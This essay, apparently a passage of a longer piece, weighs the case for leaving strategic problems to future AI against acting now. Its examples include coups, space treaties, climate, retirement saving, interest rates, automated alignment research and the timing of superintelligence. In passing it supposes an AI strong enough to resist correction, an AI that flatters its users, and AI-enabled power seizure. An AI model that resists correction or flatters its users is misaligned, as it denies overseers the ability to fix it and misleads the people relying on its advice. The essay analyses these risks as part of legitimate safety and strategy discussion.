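*Which questions can't we punt* makes a more careful case for deferral than the all-or-nothing argument. It concerns research on AI strategy, meaning what people should do to make the transition to advanced AI go well. The essay guesses that AI will increase the world's capacity for this research a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It argues that until then, researchers should concentrate on decisions that can't wait and assume that questions about later stages, such as how to govern space or align superintelligence, can be postponed unless there is a specific reason to answer them now. It still recommends a low-effort first attempt at many of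 these questions, in case this judgement is wrong.

### Problems that arrive before capable AI

Waiting for superintelligence to solve a problem doesn't help if the harm comes first. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company. Whoever succeeded would control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. They expect this to become a danger before AI seizing power for itself does, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power.

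Someone who favours deferral can answer that the defenders will have AI too. *Which questions can't we punt* predicts that AI will improve fairly continuously, so small versions of a danger should usually come before large ones. It therefore argues that there is little need to work now on preventing coups that would require very strong AI, though nearer-term coups may deserve attention. This answer is reasonable if AI helps defenders as early as it helps attackers. But a group planning a coup may need an advantage for only a few weeks, so courts and parliaments need their safeguards in place beforehand.

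People can sometimes change the order in which problems arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being, which would give people time to consult superintelligence before deciding how to settle space. Deferring that decision safely would require some diplomatic work now.

Anyone who defers a problem also needs to know when to stop deferring it. *Superintelligence 29* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared working to stop AI from turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars. A commenter replies that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, but the point when AI safety work becomes practical might not be obvious and might come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning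 researchers.

### Opportunities that close early

The best chance to deal with a problem may come long before the problem arises. The norms that countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on the use of space by about 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and if a new one lasted as long, it would still apply in the 2080s. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

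Other opportunities close because institutions are slow. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years. If technology moved ten times as fast while people didn't, MacAskill and Moorhouse say, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They point out that during the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. This may have been because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a requirement that would still have applied if an AI had analysed the trial data in a minute.

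A supporter of deferral can reply that early rules are often bad because the people writing them don't understand what they are regulating. In the comments on *Which questions can't we punt*, a defender of the essay draws a comparison with the time before the industrial revolution, when people could have predicted that humanity would become much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. Early rules may also be impossible to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* explains that the distances in space make it much harder for any central authority to keep order there than on Earth.

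This reply is convincing for detailed plans, such as how to divide up the galaxies, but weaker for a simple, temporary ban, which later generations with better advice could lift. Waiting could also make an agreement harder to reach. In a podcast, Forethought researchers discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once it is in service, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. With that advantage, the United States would have less reason to accept limits than it has today.

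### Bargains made before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. Once one country has reached superintelligence first, it no longer has a reason to make the deal.

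Whether a side prefers a guaranteed fifth or a 20 per cent chance of everything depends on how much it values a larger share. If twice the share is worth twice as much, the two options are equally good. But if the value of a share grows with its square root, each addition matters less than the one before. The guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 45 per cent as much as having everything, while the gamble is worth only 20 per cent as much. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

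The same applies within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

The winner might break its promise, so the two sides would need a way to check compliance. A supporter of deferral could argue for waiting until AI can verify and enforce treaties, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect it to help with, but by then both sides may know who is going to win. Work on the technology for checking compliance therefore has to start before the bargain is ready. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a proposal by the think tank RAND that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, partly by developing ways to verify possible agreements.

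Good relations take time to build too. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion is likely. Patel says they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

### Whether people in charge will use the advice

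An AI that knows the answer is no help if decision-makers don't ask it or don't believe it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI models, although the public could. Politicians often choose human advisers for their loyalty, and they may likewise follow AI advice only when they like it. An AI that flatters its users would make this worse.

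AI companies might also use their AI for other things. Wiblin points out that they plan to redirect AI labour to alignment and security at the critical moment, but none has committed to a particular share. Competition will give them a strong reason to keep using that labour to build better AI instead.

Leaving a problem to future AI works only if capable AI exists in time, someone assigns it to the problem, its advice reaches the people in charge, and they follow it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is only 41 per cent.

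Supporters of deferral have some reason to expect leaders to use good AI advice, since those who ignore it may lose to rivals who don't. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that AI tools for strategy are such an obvious thing to build that people will probably have them before the most radical changes. But people were slow to switch to reasoning models even when they had access, so usefulness alone may not get AI advice adopted quickly enough in a crisis that lasts months.

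People can also prepare to use AI advice while leaving the problem itself to future AI. Governments could approve secure systems for confidential work and train their staff to use them. Researchers could collect data and define questions precisely, so that AI can start work as soon as it is able. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful in an intelligence explosion.

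### A small model of the choice

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let h be the share of a problem's harm that happens or becomes irreversible before AI can help. Let p be the chance that capable AI arrives in time and people use it. The value of acting now, as a share of the total harm at stake, is

h + (1 − h)(1 − p)

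Only people acting now can prevent the early share of the harm, h. Their work is needed to prevent the rest, 1 − h, only if AI help fails to come, which has probability 1 − p. The table compares a drug search, where most of the harm can still be prevented later, with a space treaty, where most of the opportunity may soon be gone.

| Problem | h | Value of acting now if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.9 |
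|---|---|---|---|
| Drug search | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Space treaty | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value of the drug search by about two-thirds but the value of the treaty by only 9 per cent, so people who disagree about when takeoff will come could still agree on the treaty. According to Patel, Erdil thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance is more than 50 per cent. If these were the values of p for a problem due in 2029, and people were certain to use that AI, the drug search would be worth 0.82 to Erdil and less than 0.55 to Kokotajlo. The treaty would be worth 0.96 to Erdil and between 0.80 and 0.90 to Kokotajlo.

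The disagreement about the treaty is mostly about h. *Which questions can't we punt* predicts that the important decisions about space will come after AI has made strategy research far easier. If that is right, h might be as low as 0.1, and the treaty would be no more urgent than the drug search. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists space governance among the projects Forethought is working on, so the group evidently thinks some of that work can't wait.

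When h is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − p. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* separately reaches the same result: a 50 per cent chance of overwhelming AI help halves the value of work now, and a 90 per cent chance cuts it to a tenth. The commenter points out that a person's best project in one area is often more than twice as good as their best in another, so halving the value of one often won't change what they should do. The commenter also doubts that p often exceeds 90 per cent, because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, people may need the analysis early enough to persuade others, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

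The formula leaves out how much good the work would do. Suppose a drug search could prevent half of the harm from a disease, but a campaign for a space treaty had a 5 per cent chance of success. If the two harms were equally large and p were 0.9, the search would be worth 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.10, and the campaign 0.05 × 0.82, or about 0.04, so the search would be the better project even though it is less urgent. The formula also omits cost, how many people are already working on the problem, and the chance that acting early makes things worse, for example by locking a bad rule into a treaty.

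It also treats h and p as fixed, although some of the most useful work may change them. A temporary ban on interstellar probes would lower h, and giving officials secure access to AI would raise p. It doesn't cover work that makes later work better, either. In a 2014 talk, Ord argued that setting a field's direction, improving its methods and helping it grow are especially valuable early on, while other work is better left until people can see the problem more clearly. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding a large workforce at the last minute can't make up for a late start.

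Nobody has a good estimate of p. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, so people should collectively spread their efforts over a portfolio of work. One person can bet on early takeoff if others are preparing for a late one, but it would be reckless for everyone to make the same bet.

### Problems that knowledge alone won't solve

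The definition of p also assumes that if people use capable AI, it will solve the problem. That makes sense for a drug search, because nearly everyone wants a cure and lacks the knowledge to find one. But aligning AI with its users doesn't help when the users want incompatible things. Two countries can understand each other perfectly and still want the same asteroid, and if each has an excellent AI adviser, each may just become better at fighting for it.

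A supporter of deferral can reply that many conflicts last only because the two sides can't make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but a ban is very hard to verify. AI could make inspections possible without exposing other secrets, and could find compromises that human negotiators miss. It could also make the world so rich that a smaller share would be worth more than victory is now. This is a good answer where some agreement would leave both sides better off, but not where rivals are competing for control, because greater wealth can't give both of them the final say.

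Disagreements about values raise another difficulty. In 2018 MacAskill imagined a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend 10,000 years debating what matters before making irreversible choices. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) reports that some thinkers now take seriously the idea that AI could shorten it to weeks or months. Torges replies that this confuses learning, which AI can greatly speed up where there are facts to discover, with changes in what people value, which still happen at a human pace.

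For example, AI might soon explain exactly how a digital mind works. People would still have to decide whether digital minds should be able to own property or refuse work, and many might change their views only after years of living alongside them. If there are moral facts, as some philosophers believe, AI might discover the right answer long before most people accepted it. The AI's owners would then have to persuade everyone else or overrule them.

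*What would adults in the room know about AI risk* distinguishes the questions AI can answer well and safely from those that people should answer for themselves. How to share power is plausibly a question for people to answer. An AI could work out what each arrangement would lead to, and perhaps predict which one people would choose, but they would still have to choose.

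## What people put off because they expect takeoff, and what that costs if they are wrong

We lose little by leaving a problem to future AI if the problem does little harm in the meantime. But some prominent people have recommended doing this, or something close to it, for problems that get worse every year.

### Climate change

In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke at a summit on AI and energy held by a think tank that, according to Disconnect, he funds. Asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep up with its climate goals, he said "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", ITPro reported. He expected companies to save energy on their own to avoid large power bills.

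Schmidt was arguing against limits on AI, not against climate policy in general. But even if the world has already missed its climate targets, that doesn't support his argument, because every extra tonne of carbon dioxide still adds to warming.

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus replied that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies, and asked whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Elsayed-Ali (2025) pointed out that Google and Microsoft promote AI as a tool for sustainability while their own emissions have risen by 48 and 29 per cent. Those figures cover only two companies, so they are a poor measure of AI's share of world emissions. In a March commentary on data centres and utility bills, Schmidt (2026) warned that if people think companies are building AI at their expense, the backlash will be hard to reverse.

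Waiting would do much more harm if governments applied Schmidt's reasoning to all emissions. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and on the standard estimate each trillion tonnes warms it by about 0.45°C. If governments held emissions steady for 25 years while they waited for AI, they would add about 0.45°C of warming. If they cut emissions steadily to zero over the same period, they would add half as much. AI that arrived in 2051 might find a cheap way to remove the carbon dioxide from the air, but it couldn't undo the damage the warming had already done.

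### Retirement saving

"Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026. "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). He expects AI and robots to end scarcity, though he admits he is more optimistic than most people. In June, when the flotation of SpaceX made him the world's first trillionaire, according to Rogelberg (2026), he was still predicting that money would stop mattering. Unlike Musk, most people who might follow his advice can't afford for it to be wrong.

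Suppose someone saves $5,000 a year from age 35 to 65 and earns 5 per cent a year above inflation. They retire with about $332,000. If they instead follow Musk's advice and save nothing until 45, they retire with about $165,000. To catch up, they would have to save twice as much every year from 45 to 65. If Musk is right, the person who kept saving has given up only $50,000 of spending over those ten years.

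The columnist Allison Schrager, also an AI optimist, says in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that she has bet on AI through her index fund, but she denies that AI can suspend the basic laws of economics. If AI does make the world enormously rich, people who own shares, as she does, will already have a claim on the new wealth. Those who follow Musk's advice and have no savings will get some of it only through wages, which AI may push down, or through whatever governments decide to hand out.

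Charitable funds are tempted to do the opposite and spend too early. A fund of $100 million that earns 5 per cent above inflation can give away $5 million a year forever. If its trustees expect takeoff in ten years and plan to spend everything by then, they can give about $13 million a year. If takeoff comes thirty years late, the fund gives nothing for those thirty years. Governments that ignore falling birth rates because they expect robots to do the work would find it even harder to recover, since a later rise in births would take decades to add workers.

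### What interest rates show about expectations

If enough people stopped saving because they expected takeoff, borrowers would have to offer them more to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this into a way of finding out what markets expect. In the simplest textbook model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

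The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. The factor γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were sure growth was about to reach 30 per cent, it would be 31 per cent. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die soon, so both good and bad takeoffs should raise rates.

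In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) put the real yield on 30-year American government bonds at about 3 per cent in August, close to an 18-year high. The ten-year real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

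That is far below 31 per cent, but the comparison is misleading because investors may think takeoff is possible without being sure of it. Suppose a bond repays its owner in 30 years, and the money will be worthless to them if takeoff has happened by then, because they will be either dead or too rich to need it. A one-in-four chance of takeoff then cuts the bond's price by a quarter, which raises its yield from 2 per cent to only about 3. So today's rates don't show that investors dismiss takeoff, because if rates would otherwise be 2 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of takeoff could explain the whole difference.

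But heavy borrowing also raises rates, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The American government was also running a deficit of about 6 per cent of national income. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government borrowing. AI shares fell sharply in early November on fears of tighter rules for data centres, but the rate that markets expect for the ten years starting in 2036 didn't fall with them. This is weak evidence, since fears about data-centre rules in 2026 needn't change anyone's view of the 2040s.

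The most direct evidence goes against the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier. The textbook model implies that a typical release, though good news about AI, made investors expect slightly slower growth or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome.

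Other models can explain low interest rates even when people expect rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 per cent to 11. Andrews and Farboodi suggest this could happen if shareholders get most of the gains, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and save more. AI might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI brought medical treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people might save more now to afford them later.

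Economists also dispute the link between growth and interest rates in ordinary times. In Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), Menzie Chinn uses a graph from a 2016 study to question it. Chow and colleagues object to such studies because long-term expected inflation is hard to measure. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. Their data are better, but no country in the data ever expected anything like a takeoff.

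Interest rates are a poor guide to when takeoff will come. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) found that news about AI, government debt or monetary policy could not explain the rise of roughly one percentage point in the underlying short-term real rate since 2020. Higher rates also increase the reward for saving, which Musk tells people not to bother with. At 3 per cent above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $24,000 in today's money over 30 years.

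### Handing safety research to AI

AI companies also plan to leave much of the alignment problem to AI. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a person, then use many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence. It promised the project a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, but disbanded the team a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left. Work on the idea has continued, and Anthropic's agents have since beaten two human researchers on one well-defined safety problem.

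The plan's basic idea is sensible because an AI no more capable than its makers should be easier to align and check than a superintelligence, and it could help align a slightly better one, and so on. But people have to trust the first AI's research before building on it. A trial will probably show if a new drug doesn't work, but a flawed alignment method might pass every test on AI too weak to do much damage, then fail on the first AI strong enough to resist correction.

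The plan also depends on what the company does with the rest of its AI researchers. Suppose that, at the human pace, solving alignment would take ten more years and getting from the first automated researcher to superintelligence would take five. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives after six months, with the alignment work half done. To finish the alignment work in time, the company would have to hold back its other research for six months or give alignment a much larger share of its AI labour.

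Alignment differs from climate change and retirement because if takeoff comes decades late, so does the need for aligned superintelligence. Postponing the work specific to superintelligence would therefore do relatively little harm. The more harmful mistake is to expect a long period in which AI is good at research but not yet dangerous, and then get a short one.

### When the thing delayed is superintelligence

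In the cases so far, people put off other things while they wait for AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should delay launching superintelligence itself. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so each year of delay could also mean deaths that it would have prevented.

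His first model has only two options, to launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everybody instead, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

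In the second model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some of the people who might have benefited die. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the lower risk outweighs these deaths. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the same assumptions.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which it is best to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
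|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a fall of 10 per cent takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. When safety research is slow, it is best to launch even at a very high risk, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Bostrom concludes that in many cases people should move quickly to AI of roughly human ability, then pause briefly before full deployment.

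The results change a good deal if people care less about the distant future. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The model also overstates how many people would die in the early years of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate, which for a life expectancy of 40 years is 2.5 per cent a year, or about 200 million people. The true number is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day. A more realistic death rate, low now and rising as today's population ages, would favour longer waits.

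Bostrom counts only people alive today and says other considerations would matter to an overall judgement. Counting future generations would make a long delay much easier to justify.

The best-known opposing case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In an online supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky answers the general argument that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed. He writes that this would be true "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people". He calls "now or never" a false choice, because people could take the time to do the job properly. Meanwhile, medical research could continue with the help of narrower AI, and doctors could preserve the brains of the dying until someone learned to revive them. He also says nobody has asked the sick or their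 families whether they want to take this gamble.

The point about a false choice applies to Bostrom's first model but not to his second, which is about how long to wait. Brain preservation is a better answer because it could reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. If it could save half of the people who die during the delay, the best wait in the table's second row would rise from about 9 years to 15. But hardly anyone arranges for it now, and nobody knows whether revival will ever be possible.

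The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Bostrom's model, too, never launching is best if the risk is 99 per cent and safety research makes no progress. They differ mostly about how large the risk is, how fast research can reduce it, and whether anyone may take such a risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it, a question that arithmetic can't settle.

### Whether talk of superintelligence crowds out present harms

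Critics of the whole subject complain that worrying about superintelligence makes people put off dealing with the AI they already have. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Those problems included racial and gender bias, military robots and accidents with self-driving cars. If takeoff is decades away, neglecting them for years in order to prepare early would do a lot of harm.

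Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed work that would help with both weak and strong AI. He argued that AI researchers should value benefit to society over technical progress for its own sake, and that they should study problems the two kinds share, such as how to stop a machine from causing harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal. For example, a drone might kill civilians while hunting terrorists, or a superintelligence might attack people in order to succeed on the stock market. He also argued that governments should build closer links with computer scientists so that they can write better rules for either kind of AI.

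The third proposal is the strongest, because officials who understand AI are useful whenever takeoff comes. The overlap is only partial, though, because finding out whether a bank's software discriminates against some applicants takes investigators and access to records, which research on superintelligence doesn't provide.

Crawford also assumes that attention to one danger takes attention from the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but not about research budgets or parliamentary time, where more for one subject does mean less for another.

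### Acting without knowing the date

Ord's advice to spread work across early and late dates suits anything people can divide, such as money or research staff. A saver who sees a 30 per cent chance that savings won't matter in 30 years can treat a real return of 3 per cent as if it were 1.8 per cent, which is a reason to save somewhat less but not to stop. Spreading bets works badly for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether a country should launch a superintelligence.

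Another rule is to favour work that would be worth doing whenever takeoff comes, whether in three years or thirty. Training officials to understand AI qualifies. Detailed safety rules for the models of 2026 may not, because the AI of 2056 will probably work differently. The weakness of this rule is that it leaves out necessary work that matters enormously if takeoff comes at one time and not at all if it comes at another, such as emergency plans for a takeoff next year.

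People can also agree in advance on signs that would make them change course, but this works only if the signs come early enough to act on. A warning one year ahead comes too late for a company that needs two years to prepare its safety methods.

What people do until the sign appears also matters. A saver can stop within a month if abundance arrives but can't get back ten lost years of compound interest, so the sensible default is to keep saving, and likewise to keep cutting emissions. A company can delay launching a superintelligence but can't undo a launch, so its default should be to wait until the AI has passed agreed tests, though that will be hard with rivals close behind. Real interest rates are a poor sign to watch because economists disagree about why they have risen. The share of AI research done by AI is a better one, but the companies hold the data, and a company eager to launch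 has an incentive to measure it generously.
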